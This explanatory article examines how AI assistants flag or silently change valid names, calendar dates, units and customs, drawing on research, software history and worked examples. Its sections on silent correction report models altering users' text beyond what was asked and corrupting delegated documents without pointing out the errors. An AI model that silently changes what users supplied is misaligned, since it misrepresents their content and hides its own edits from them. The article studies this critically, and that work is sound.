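# When AI Assistants Treat Unfamiliar Names, Dates, Units and Customs as Errors

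## What does it mean for an assistant to treat a valid convention as an error?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests in ordinary language. People use these programs to draft letters, fill in forms and tidy documents, and the names, dates, measurements and customs they enter follow the conventions of where they live. A convention is any form or practice that is correct within a community. If a convention is rare in the text an assistant learned from, the assistant may treat a correct use of it as the user's mistake.

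A user might ask an assistant, "Write a short letter to Kim Min-ji. Tell her that Sutrisno will hand over the 3 rai of land near Chiang Mai on 1 March 2569." Everything in this request is correct. Kim is a family name, which comes first in Korean names. Sutrisno is an Indonesian mononym, a full legal name made up of a single name. A rai is a Thai unit of land equal to 1,600 square metres. Thailand counts years in the Buddhist Era, which is 543 years ahead of the Gregorian calendar, so the handover is in 2026.

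An assistant can keep all four forms as written, convert them on request, or ask a neutral question, such as which calendar the letter should use. If the user adds that the reader does not know Thai measures, for example, the letter can give 4,800 square metres. None of these responses treats the user's form as wrong, but flagging and silent correction do. Flagging leaves the form in place but marks or questions it as a possible mistake. Silent correction changes what the user supplied without saying so.

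| In the request | A flag | A silent correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Min-ji | "Did you mean Min-ji Kim?" | The letter goes to "Min-ji Kim" |
| Sutrisno | "Please add the missing surname" | The letter gives him an invented surname |
| 3 rai | "Is 'rai' a typing error?" | "3 acres" |
| 1 March 2569 | "This date is centuries away. Please check it" | "1 March 2026" |

The damage varies. Changing three rai to three acres makes the land more than two and a half times as large. Changing the Thai year to 2026 is accurate, but nobody requested it, and the letter no longer matches a lease that carries the Thai year. An assistant that announces such a change is still correcting something that was right, but the user can at least reverse it.

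### Four behaviours that studies often run together

Research on language models and culture covers at least four things: not knowing a convention, choosing another form by default, flagging a valid form as an error, and silently changing it. Only the last two are false corrections, in which the assistant flags or changes something that was right. Researchers have studied the first two far more.

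Ignorance is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can ask a question and mark the answer. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions sourced natively in many languages, sorts the tested models' wrong answers by type. In 47.3% of them, the model had misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, though the answers still read fluently. This was the largest group of errors for every model. The weakness is serious, but it is weak evidence of how the same models would treat a form that a user had typed. A model may copy the word "rai" correctly into a letter without being able to define it. It may also change a valid Buddhist Era year as if it were a mistake, even if it can convert such years correctly.

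A default is the form a system uses or expects when nobody has specified one. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) examines 93 stories that three models wrote in Urdu. Several models wrote grammatical Urdu but did not follow Pakistani naming conventions, and some stories drifted towards Western settings. The stories also contained long dashes, which are conventional in English prose but not in Urdu. The models were writing new stories, so they did not alter any user's text.

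An assistant makes a silent correction when it replaces a form the user has already supplied, such as changing "2569" to "2026". If the user only asks for a letter dated today, writing "2026" is a default, because the user hasn't supplied a form. Studies of defaults therefore show the direction in which an assistant is likely to err when it rewrites something, but not how often it does so.

There is much less evidence on flagging. The closest large test is *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada. It reports that none of the nine earlier cultural benchmarks it was compared with had tested whether models can judge cultural errors. Three models wrote 1,050 responses to everyday requests set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two other models marked the cultural and linguistic errors, and the final set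 kept only the marked passages that every human validator agreed were wrong. Ten models then had to find those errors.

The two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, reached a precision of 0.46 and 0.48. Precision is the share of flags that hit a real error, so more than half of what these models flagged matched nothing on the agreed list. Some of those flags may still have been right, because the list is conservative and would have left out a debatable error on which the validators split. The text also came from models, so no user's own convention was at stake. When the researchers gave a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of cultural errors, its recall (the share of errors found) rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Telling a model to be alert to culture may produce more flags that match the list and more that don't.

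The clearest examples of silent correction come from old documents, where the original survives for comparison. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) tested language models as a last step after optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text. In one case, the recognition software read the Latin word "possessores" correctly, but the language model changed it to the Spanish "poseedores". Both are real words, and the surrounding text is in Spanish, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the change.

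That model had at least been told to make corrections. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examines models instructed only to transcribe historical documents from Uruguay, some of which corrected spelling, punctuation and capitals anyway. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) argues that a model which silently modernises the vocabulary of a primary source has altered the source, however plausible the result. This is true even if the new text is easier to read. The same reasoning applies to a living person's name, except that the person can also be annoyed by the change.

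### How a language model acquires its defaults

An assistant's text comes from a language model, which developers train in two stages. In the first and much longer stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet.

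Nobody writes a rule that surnames come last or that years begin with 20. Forms that are frequent in the text end up with high probabilities, and rare forms with low ones. But frequency in the text depends on who wrote it and in which language. A year such as 2569 is ordinary on a Thai receipt and very unusual in an English letter. The model has no separate record of which rare forms are slips and which are somebody's everyday usage, except in so far as the surrounding text helps to tell them apart. (Some rare forms really are slips, of course, and more often in some settings than in others.)

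McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out what this kind of training should do to a model's answers. Their reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The middle term, the likelihood, is how well the input fits the output. The last term, the prior, is how likely the output is as text, regardless of the input. If the model has learned a task perfectly, the likelihood rules out every answer but the right one, so the prior makes no difference. If it has learned the task less well, the prior can lead it to choose a common wrong answer over a rare right one.

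The researchers tested this with rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took ordinary sentences, changed one word to something grammatical but unlikely, encoded the result and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode it. One sentence asked whether people were building "a bridge of their owl". GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose the model gives "bjy" a 99% chance if the hidden word was "owl" and a 1% chance if it was "own", but rates "own" a thousand times more likely than "owl" at that point in the sentence. Then "own" comes out about ten times more likely overall, even though the model has nearly mastered the cipher.

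Across all the altered sentences, both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. In another decoding, GPT-4 changed the location of a filmmaking scene from Indonesia to Indianapolis. The "owl" sentence is relevant here because it was correct as written and merely improbable, although none of this tested cultural conventions. McCoy and colleagues add that the tendency to produce likely words is useful when a sentence contains a real typing error.

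A later, more accurate model showed the same effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the cipher test on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy was 92% when the right answer was the most probable kind of text and 47% when it was the least probable. GPT-4 had scored 51% and 13% in the earlier study, so o1 was much more accurate overall but still did far worse on improbable answers. If the Bayesian account is right, an assistant should be least likely to alter an unfamiliar name or year when it only has to copy it, and more likely to do so when it has to translate, reformat or summarise the surrounding text. The experiments did not test this prediction directly, because they used English sentences and puzzles.

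In the second stage of training, developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that people prefer, so that it follows instructions and is helpful. Most people who type "teh" are glad to get "the", so this training could teach a model to correct text by habit, but the evidence is mixed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task called Resisting Correction, in which a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. Small models usually managed it, and larger ones failed more often. The problem was stronger in two families of models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, that had been trained to follow instructions, although one would expect that training to help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran the task on newer models and found that all of them did better as they reasoned for longer.

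Failure to leave a typo alone looks like a fading problem, at least when the instruction is explicit and the text is a single sentence. But *When Copying Is Hard* (October 2026) reports that current models still fall short when they have to reproduce a long passage from their input. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) offers two reasons. First, small error rates compound, so a model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time will get 100 tokens right in about nine attempts out of ten, but 5,000 tokens right in fewer than one in a hundred. Second, training for helpfulness may favour shortening and rearranging over exact repetition, though this is a conjecture more than a finding. The compounding errors complicate the study of false correction, because some changes to an unfamiliar name will be random copying mistakes. Only a consistent drift towards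 the common form points to a model that defaults to it.

### "Falsehoods programmers believe"

Software had trouble with valid conventions long before language models. In *Your last name contains invalid characters*, published on 17 June 2010, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described typing his surname into a web form and getting the title as an error message because of the hyphen. He objected to the message treating his name as the problem more than to the system's inability to store a hyphen, and he proposed a replacement message saying that the system could not process such names.

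Patrick McKenzie, a programmer who had lived in Japan for several years, replied the same day with a list of 40 assumptions about names, all of them false. McKenzie (2010) starts from the principle that whatever people tell you their name is, is their name. Behind each entry sits a default that some programmer has built into a system, usually without noticing. Five of them, in paraphrase:

- *Everyone has the same number of names.* The default is a form with a fixed set of compulsory boxes, typically two. Sutrisno cannot submit it.
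- *Names have an order, and one ordering scheme will work everywhere.* The default is usually given name first, so Kim Min-ji ends up under M.
- *People share a last name with their relatives.* The default is an inherited surname. Many Icelanders instead have a patronymic, a name formed from the father's given name.
- *Names fit in ASCII.* ASCII is an early character set with unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation, so the default is the English alphabet. A reader called Daniël reported under Graham-Cumming's post that he got the same error message. (The hyphen is in ASCII, so the form that rejected Graham-Cumming had an even narrower default.)
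- *People whose names break the system are oddities who should have had a normal name, like 田中太郎.* This is Tanaka Tarō, family name first, roughly a Japanese John Smith. The joke works because the "normal" name would itself break many English-language systems.

Removing one default assumption can introduce another. In the comments under Graham-Cumming's post, a reader from Spain, where people have two surnames, complained that Google's address book treated the last word of a name as the surname, and asked for separate fields. Another reader, who has only one name, replied that separate fields exclude people with a single name.

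Other programmers took up the format. Noah Sussman's list about time appeared in June 2012, when Boing Boing's *falsehoods programmers believe* (2012) introduced it as a riff on McKenzie's. Its opening entries include the beliefs that a day always has 24 hours and a year always has 365 days. Those entries still assume the Gregorian calendar, even when they correct the length of February. *More falsehoods programmers believe about time* adds the belief that every time zone differs from universal time by a whole number of hours, which is false in India, where the offset includes a half hour. Michael Tandy's *Falsehoods programmers believe about addresses* (2016) gives a real counterexample for each entry. For example, the Royal Opera House in London has no building number, and there is a 0 Egmont Road in Middlesbrough. Kevin Deldycke has gathered many such lists into one collection, which dates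 to September 2016 and was still receiving updates in August 2025 (Ecosyste.ms, *Falsehoods Programmers Believe in*).

These lists show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are or how much work it takes to allow for them. One commenter on Graham-Cumming's post defended the omissions on the grounds that a team behind schedule will handle the most common cases and leave the rest for later. A check that rejects digits in a name probably catches more typing slips than real names. But the valid forms that such checks reject cluster in particular languages and countries, so the people affected are not a random sample.

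### Why a fluent rewrite is harder to catch than a rejected entry

When the web form rejected Graham-Cumming's name, he could see which entry had failed, complain about it in public and decide whether to drop the hyphen. A flag from an assistant works in much the same way. It is tiresome, as when a spell-checker underlines one's own surname, but it leaves what the user wrote in place, and the user can overrule it.

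Older software sometimes rewrote names as well. Yahoo changed the second capital in Graham-Cumming's surname to a small letter, and airlines issued his tickets to JOHN GRAHAMCUMMING. Hilton describes the reverse case of Kees de Kooter, who keeps a list of websites that capitalize the small "d" in his surname. These programs applied fixed rules, so they got the same surname wrong in the same way every time. Its owner usually saw the error, and a programmer could find and remove the line of code responsible.

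With a language model there may be no such line, and the behaviour can vary within a single page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that in the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) but left "permamentes" (for "permanentes") unchanged. A user who finds one unusual form intact therefore learns little about the next one. The model also writes the text around the altered form, so the change doesn't stand out. A letter to "Min-ji Kim" about "3 acres" reads normally, and no error message prompts its reader to look again.

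The amount of unwanted change in practice depends on the task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to make only grammar edits to essays that people had written in 2021, before such assistants were widely used. The edits still changed the essays' meaning significantly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested longer jobs. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and recipes, and asked for an edit and then its exact reversal, ten times in a row. A perfect model would return the original document. After those 20 steps, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all the models was about half. The errors were infrequent but severe,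 and the models did not point them out.

That experiment was not designed to test conventions, and most of the damage may have nothing to do with them. Its scoring would also have missed some of the cases that matter here. Laban and colleagues compared the meaning of documents rather than their wording to avoid penalizing harmless changes, so a recipe that came back with 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g lost no marks. That is sensible for most purposes, but it means that an accurate conversion nobody requested, the equivalent of changing 2569 to 2026, could count as a perfect result.

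A second model may not catch what the first one changed. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes conversations in which a model silently revised the record of what someone had said earlier. In a preliminary check across several models, the other models rarely detected the revisions unless the researchers told them what to look for.

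## What goes wrong with family-first names, single names and patronymics?

The letter about land near Chiang Mai contained a family-first name, Kim Min-ji, and a mononym, Sutrisno. W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, describes many other systems in its guide to personal names and warns that real usage is usually more complicated than its examples. The table gives one real name for each of the main systems.

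| System | Name | Parts, in order | Polite short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Mao Zedong | family name, given name | Mr Mao |
| Korean | Ban Ki-moon | family name, given name | Mr Ban |
| Japanese | Murakami Haruki | family name, given name | Murakami-san |
| Vietnamese | Nguyễn Tấn Dũng | family name, middle name, given name | Mr Dũng |
| Hungarian | Bartók Béla | family name, given name | Mr Bartók |
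| Indonesian mononym | Suharto | one name | Mr Suharto |
| South Indian | Viswanathan Anand | father's name, own name | Mr Anand |
| Icelandic | Björk Guðmundsdóttir | given name, "Guðmundur's daughter" | Björk |
| Russian | Boris Nikolayevich Yeltsin | given name, patronymic, family name | Boris Nikolayevich |
| Malay | Mahathir bin Mohamad | own name, "son of", father's name | Dr Mahathir |
| Malaysian Indian | Ramasamy a/l Palanisamy | own name, "son of", father's name | Professor Ramasamy |
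| Arabic | Mohammed bin Salman Al Saud | given name, "son of", father's name, family name | Prince Mohammed |
| Spanish | Gabriel García Márquez | given name, father's surname, mother's surname | Señor García |

Chinese and Vietnamese names both begin with the family name, but Vietnamese speakers address people by their given name even on formal occasions, so the former prime minister Nguyễn Tấn Dũng is Mr Dũng, not Mr Nguyễn.

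A patronymic changes with every generation. Björk's father is named Guðmundur Gunnarsson because his own father was Gunnar, and the three share no surname. Malay names put a separate word before the father's name, "bin" for a son and "binti" for a daughter. Many Malaysian Indians write "a/l" (*anak lelaki*, son of) or "a/p" (*anak perempuan*, daughter of), and a form that accepts only letters will reject the slash. An Arabic name can also include the name of the person's child. W3C's example begins "Abu Karim Muhammad", meaning Muhammad, father of Karim, and continues with the names of Muhammad's father and grandfather.

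Many people in Indonesia and parts of southern India have only one name. Some southern Indians put their father's name or its initial before their own. The chess champion Viswanathan Anand does this, so "Viswanathan", which looks like his first name, is his father's name.

### Splitting a name into two boxes

Suppose a user pastes in a guest list and asks an assistant for a spreadsheet with separate columns for first and last names. The guests include Ban Ki-moon, Nguyễn Tấn Dũng, Suharto, Björk Guðmundsdóttir and Gabriel García Márquez.

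The simplest rule treats the last word as the surname. It makes Ki-moon and Dũng into surnames and García into one of García Márquez's first names. It records Björk's patronymic as a family name and leaves one of Suharto's name columns empty. Every word the user typed is still in the spreadsheet, so a quick check will find nothing missing. The mistake shows up later, when another program prints the list surname first and Ban Ki-moon appears as "Ki-moon, Ban".

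More sophisticated parsing rules are of limited help. In a comment on a draft of the W3C guide, Cowan (2011) called automated name parsing "very error-prone", because a three-word name does not show where the surname starts. The surname is two words in Gabriel García Márquez but one in John Stuart Mill. W3C therefore advises designers to consider whether they need separate boxes for given and family names, and to store the full name as the person gives it wherever possible.

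An empty surname box like Suharto's becomes a bigger problem when the form requires a surname. According to W3C, people with one name then type "." or "Mr." to get past the form. An assistant filling in the form for someone may invent a surname or ask for one, as with Sutrisno, or enter the same name twice. Official documents can also mislead. American visas show a single name in the surname field and "FNU", for "first name unknown", in the other, even though the person has no other name.

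In 2022, Indonesia's Ministry of Home Affairs issued a regulation that requires names in new identity records to have at least two words but leaves existing names as they are. An assistant that asks for a second name is therefore wrong about Sutrisno, who is an adult, but roughly in line with official policy for a baby born this year. The second word need not be a surname. Neither of the two names of Joko Widodo, the president at the time, is a family name, so he would still have to give a false answer on a form that requires a surname.

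The best evidence on how a model learns to split names wrongly comes from a tagger, a program that labels the words in a text but does not write text itself. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes one that finds names and other private details in many languages. Some of its training text was translated from English with placeholders for given and family names. The Korean translations often kept the placeholders in English order, and software then filled them with made-up names. As a result, only 3.7% of the names in the training data put the family name first, compared with 87.8% in the test data. The tagger labeled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names.

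Graehl then put the family name first in the affected Chinese, Japanese and Korean examples and retrained the tagger. In three runs, its average F1 score across seven languages, which combines precision and recall, rose by between 1.4 and 1.9 points. Japanese improved the most, and the effect in Korean varied from run to run. The tagger differs from a chat assistant and learned from a much smaller and more unusual set of text, but the case is still useful because the default has a known cause.

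No one seems to have published a test of how often assistants reverse family-first names when asked to make an unrelated edit to a document full of them. How often a current model would address the letter to "Min-ji Kim" is therefore unknown.

### Sorting, greeting and citing

A program uses whatever it has identified as the surname. The next table applies the last-word rule to the five guests' names and compares the result with what each guest would expect.

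| Guest | Surname under the rule | Greeting that results | Greeting at home | Filed at home under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Ki-moon | Ki-moon | Mr Ki-moon | Mr Ban | Ban |
| Nguyễn Tấn Dũng | Dũng | Mr Dũng | Mr Dũng | Dũng |
| Suharto | Suharto | Mr Suharto | Mr Suharto | Suharto |
| Björk Guðmundsdóttir | Guðmundsdóttir | Ms Guðmundsdóttir | Björk | Björk |
| Gabriel García Márquez | Márquez | Señor Márquez | Señor García | García Márquez |

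The Vietnamese row is right only by accident, because the rule treats the given name as a surname and a polite letter needs the given name. If an assistant correctly identifies Nguyễn as the family name and then applies English manners, it will write "Dear Mr Nguyễn", which is worse. So an assistant needs to know both what each part of the name is and which part people use. Sorting can also require knowing the regional convention. W3C notes that someone in one part of the Spanish-speaking world may look for a double surname under its first half, and someone in another part under its second.

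Software makers have started to separate these questions. The Unicode Consortium (2023), which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, has published data for formatting names by context, usage and length, since a name is written differently in an email greeting than on a diploma. The scheme works only on names whose parts somebody has already labelled, so it doesn't help with splitting a name into its parts.

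A model that can state the Vietnamese rule may still not use it when writing a letter. In *CultureForest* (2026), a test of everyday customs in 53 countries and regions, all 14 leading models answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to judge each of the four options separately, the best, GPT-5.2, got all four right on only 53% of the questions. The questions cover customs of every kind, so the drop for names may be smaller or larger.

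Mistakes in citations do more lasting damage because other people copy them. If an assistant treats the last word of every name as the surname, Ban Ki-moon becomes "Ki-moon, B.", Gabriel García Márquez becomes "Márquez, G. G.", and Björk Guðmundsdóttir becomes "Guðmundsdóttir, B.", although few Icelanders would address her by her patronymic. Suharto had only one name, so there is no initial to add.

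The best-documented case is Bùi Tường Phong, the Vietnamese computer scientist behind a standard method of shading three-dimensional images. *The Life and Legacy of Bui Tuong Phong* (Oh, Tran and Kim, 2024) traces fifty years of references to him. A 1974 dissertation gave his name as "Bui Tuong-Phong", an influential 1976 paper as "Bui-Tuong Phong", and another 1976 paper as "B.T. Phong". The ACM Digital Library, where computer scientists look for such work, still lists him as "Phong, Bui Tuong". Readers can't tell how to group the parts of his name from his own article, cited more than 5,000 times, because he wrote it without hyphens.

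Oh and colleagues first concluded that his family name was Bùi, because Bùi is a common surname in Vietnam. The convention made this a sensible guess, but it was wrong. After they published it, his daughter wrote to explain that her grandfather had added the middle name to the surname to make it stand out. The family name is Bùi Tường, as a 1982 textbook had correctly stated. An assistant that knew Vietnamese naming conventions perfectly would probably have made the same mistake.

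Tests of language models' citations catch only part of this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the references to 931 papers, with web search allowed. The first author's surname was right in 90.7% of the answers, and all the surnames were right in 79.6%. Of the 310 answers that got the first surname right but not the full list, a third left out co-authors. Another 27%, or about 84 of all 2,793 answers, differed only in formatting, such as the handling of accents, surnames with several words, or prefixes like the Irish "Ó".

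Rao and Callison-Burch treat these differences as artefacts, not wrong authors. That is fair if the aim is to find invented references, but a reader given a surname without its first word will look under a different letter of the alphabet. They did not test family-first order. Such a test would need a carefully checked answer key, because a benchmark that used a record like "Phong, Bui Tuong" would mark the correct citation as an error.

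It would also need a human baseline. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that reversed first and last names were frequent in the references of all the conference proceedings it examined, including those from 2021, before most researchers had an AI assistant.

### When the order is already lost

The order of a romanised East Asian name (one written in Latin letters) may be unclear. Many people from China, Korea and Japan reverse their names when they write in English, and many don't. If an author signs a paper as Lin Yang, readers can't tell from the name alone whether she is Ms Lin, in Chinese order, or Ms Yang, who has already reversed her name for foreign readers. Lin and Yang are both common Chinese surnames, and both also occur as given names.

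An assistant can still guess the more likely order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten Chinese authors in a certain journal put their given name first. Treating the last word as the surname will then be right for about 90 of every 100 such names, but nothing in the names will identify the other ten. In the English edition of a Chinese newspaper, the same rule would be wrong nearly every time. The useful evidence lies outside the name, in the Chinese characters, the author's own website, or a neighbouring name whose order is obvious. (Ban Ki-moon is easier, because the hyphen joins the two syllables of the given name.) Even assuming that the surname comes first because a name looks Korean is a guess about the person's culture, and it has its own risks.

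The order of a Japanese name in English has become harder to guess. For more than a century, most Japanese people put their given names first in English. Since January 2020, the government has put the family name first in its own English documents, and it capitalizes the whole family name where readers might otherwise mistake the order. Newspapers and individuals can use either order. Izumi and Masaki can each be a surname or a given name, so the surname in "Izumi Masaki" may be Izumi in a ministry's press release and Masaki in an older paper.

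An assistant also can't keep the original name order in every translation, because English writers conventionally turn Bartók Béla into Béla Bartók but leave Mao Zedong unchanged. Knowing a naming convention can also cause errors. If a Korean woman has already reversed her name to Min-ji Kim, an assistant that has learned to expect the family name first may treat Min-ji as her surname.

Researchers build the same assumptions into their own tools. *Quantifying gender imbalance in East Asian academia* (2023) extracted authors' first names from a database that does not list them separately. It treats the last word of a name as the surname and, for authors in East Asia, tries every possible first name in front of it. "Gil Dong Hong" yields the candidates "Gil" and "Gil Dong", and the second is right. If the name were written in Korean order, as "Hong Gil Dong", the candidates would be "Hong"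 and "Hong Gil", both wrong.

The original script does not always settle the matter. Japanese names written in characters usually have no space between the family and given names, so *Integration of Japanese Papers Into the DBLP Data Set* (2017), on a project to add Japanese authors to a computer science bibliography, used a dictionary of names to find the boundary. It also stored a status with each name in case the match had failed. W3C gives the example of the family name 東海林, which people may read as either Tōkairin or Shōji. Conversely, at least four surnames written differently in Japanese become Shōji in Latin letters.

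Romanised Chinese names can cause errors when a program has to decide which papers belong to which author. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes a program that never merged two different people when it had their names in Chinese characters. With names in pinyin, the standard romanisation, its precision fell to 0.953, so nearly one match in twenty was false. The two sets of papers were different, so the spelling may not explain the whole drop.

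### Translating a name

Translation also requires deciding which language to read a name in. The characters 潘基文 are read Ban Ki-moon in Korean and Pan Jiwen in Mandarin. A Chinese newspaper properly uses the Mandarin reading, but an English translation has to restore the Korean one, or readers will not know who the article is about. If the Mandarin reading is kept, Nguyễn Tấn Dũng likewise becomes Ruan Jinyong.

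*HERIT* (2026), a paper on translating the annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty, shows a model making this mistake. Court officials wrote the annals in Chinese characters, and Hunyuan-MT-7B, a Chinese translation model, rendered the name of a man called Jo Eunggyu as Zhao Yingkui, the Mandarin reading of the same characters. In another entry, the king pardons someone named Eo Sahan, but the model did not recognise the name. It translated the characters by their meanings and produced "Yu Yu thinks of Han". A version of Qwen3 32B with extra training on human translations of the annals got both names right. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

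The second mistake is easier to notice because "Yu Yu thinks of Han" makes no sense in context, whereas Zhao Yingkui could be another person's name. Speech translation systems made the same kind of error before chat assistants existed. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022) examined a system that translated speech into Italian and found that its most common errors with people's names were leaving them out or replacing them with different names. Training on more languages raised the share of correct names.

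Some changes to a name in translation are harmless, and an assistant need not resist them. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) make the clearest attempt to separate harmless changes from errors in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*. They tested the automatic scores that researchers use to grade translations, using pairs of English sentences that differed in one respect. The difference was an error in 1,031 pairs and acceptable in 334. Changing a duke to a king counted as an error, while removing the space from a romanised name such as "Zhong Yong" or adding the Chinese characters in brackets was acceptable. Neither group includes reversed name order.

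Their line is sensible for historians reading a translation, but where to draw it depends on the purpose. A space that doesn't matter to a reader of Confucius affected the search for first names above, because "Gil Dong Hong" has two candidates and "Gildong Hong" has one. On a visa application or an airline ticket, a missing space can prevent a match and lead to a query at the desk.

### Finding and matching names

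Anonymisation, the removal of details that identify people, depends on a program recognising names. If the program takes an unfamiliar name for an ordinary word, it leaves the name in the text. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that could also be something else and put them in short passages that could be read in more than one way. Language models consistently mishandled broad classes of these names. The study tested recognition, so it shows why a model might miss a name, but not whether it would alter one.

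Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, adapted an American test of anonymisers to Malaysia. They generated conversations in Malaysian English and Malay, with local names, addresses and identity numbers, and ran them through eight anonymisers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to identify the person from the remaining text. It succeeded with 96% to 98% of the original texts in which the details were explicit. After Claude Haiku 4.5 anonymised those texts, using either of two sets of instructions, the success rate was 23% to 29%. With the six other tools, it was 39% to 68%.

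The smaller, specialised tools also failed, either by removing too little or by removing too much. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left 18% of people identifiable in Malaysian English when their details were in standard form and 59% when they were not. Microsoft's anonymiser, Presidio, did somewhat better than most of its rivals in Malay, but only by deleting so much that the text hardly resembled the original. The language model was clearly the best choice here. These figures, however, cover identification as a whole. Each text stated one of nine kinds of direct identifier, so a name was the main clue in only about one text in nine, and the results do not show whether names with "bin" or "a/l" fared worse than others.

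Matching is the reverse task, in which a program decides whether two different spellings belong to the same person. Banks do this when they check customers against sanctions lists. On the pairs of records in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), language models scored 98% to 99%, compared with 91.3% for a set of fixed rules. The rules tended to match records of different people. The models typically failed to match records of the same person when the names were in different scripts.

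Wrongly rejecting a match is similar to false correction, since the model treats a legitimate spelling as evidence of a different person. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) gives one reason for this, drawn from earlier work on Indian scripts. In that work, the models rejected many matching pairs but still scored them much higher than non-matching pairs. Much of the problem, though not all of it, came from a threshold set too high for names that had changed script.

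## What goes wrong with dates in other calendars and formats?

Ownership of the land near Chiang Mai transfers on 1 March 2569, which is 1 March 2026 in the Gregorian calendar. The table gives that day in seven other calendars that people use today.

| Calendar | How it differs from the Gregorian | 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thai Buddhist | same months and days, year number 543 higher | 1 March 2569 |
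| Japanese (wareki) | same months and days, years count from the start of an imperial era | 1 March, Reiwa 8 |
| Islamic (Hijri) | 12 lunar months, 354 or 355 days in all | 12 Ramadan 1447 (Saudi Arabia) |
| Persian | solar year that begins at the March equinox | 10 Esfand 1404 |
| Ethiopian | 12 months of 30 days and a short thirteenth, year number seven or eight lower | 22 Yekatit 2018 |
| Hebrew | lunar months, with an extra month in seven years out of 19 | 12 Adar 5786 |
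| Chinese | lunar months, with an extra month every two or three years | 13th day of the first month |

The extra months keep the Hebrew and Chinese calendars in step with the seasons. The Hijri calendar has none, so Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each Gregorian year.

A date that looks ordinary can be riskier than one that looks strange. A year such as 2569 or 5786 stands out in an English letter, but the Ethiopian date 22/6/2018 looks exactly like 22 June 2018. An assistant that read it that way would see no reason to question it and would be nearly eight years out. The Persian and Hijri calendars are easy to confuse because both count from 622. The Persian year 1405 began in March 2026, but Hijri 1405 began in 1984.

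### Three conversions

You subtract 543 from a Thai Buddhist Era year to get the Gregorian year, so 2569 is 2026. A program that assumes the year is already Gregorian may add 543 instead and get 3112. Thais also shorten the year to two digits, so 1/3/69 on a new receipt means 2026, not 1969. In older documents, subtracting 543 can give the wrong year. Until 1940 the Thai year began on 1 April, so January 2482 fell in 1940, not 1939.

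Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7. The Heisei era began in 1989, so Heisei 27 is 2015 (1988 + 27), and ten years later is 2025. The Reiwa era began on 1 May 2019, so 2025 is its seventh year (2025 − 2018). Adding ten to the era year gives "Heisei 37", which never occurred because the Heisei era ended in its thirty-first year.

Even so, an assistant shouldn't treat every such year as an error. The next era's name was not announced until 2019, so earlier documents that used wareki for later dates had to give them in Heisei years. A driving licence issued in 2016 might expire in Heisei 33 (2021), and a loan schedule from 2010 might run to Heisei 37 (2025). Those dates were correct when the documents were issued, and changing them would make a copy unfaithful.

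The date 12 Ramadan 1447 has no single Gregorian equivalent. A Hijri month traditionally begins when someone sees the new crescent moon, and authorities in different countries may start it a day apart. Saudi Arabia began Ramadan 1447 on 18 February 2026 and Indonesia's government began it on 19 February, so 12 Ramadan was 1 March in Riyadh and 2 March in Jakarta. A Hijri day also begins at sunset, so a child born in Riyadh at nine in the evening on 28 February was also born on 12 Ramadan.

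Software usually converts Islamic dates with a fixed table. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about Islam that converts dates by the rules of Umm al-Qura, Saudi Arabia's official calendar. The assistant adds a note to each answer that the actual date depends on local moon sighting. An assistant that relied on the table alone might wrongly tell a user in Jakarta that Ramadan had begun there on the 18th.

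### Is 03/04/2026 in March or April?

Gregorian dates can be ambiguous too. In most countries that write dates this way, 03/04/2026 means 3 April, but in the United States it means March 4. The same ambiguity affects 132 days a year, made up of the first twelve days of every month except the one where the day and month match, such as 5/5. A date like 13/04/2026 is unambiguous, but a system that reads the month first may reject it as invalid.

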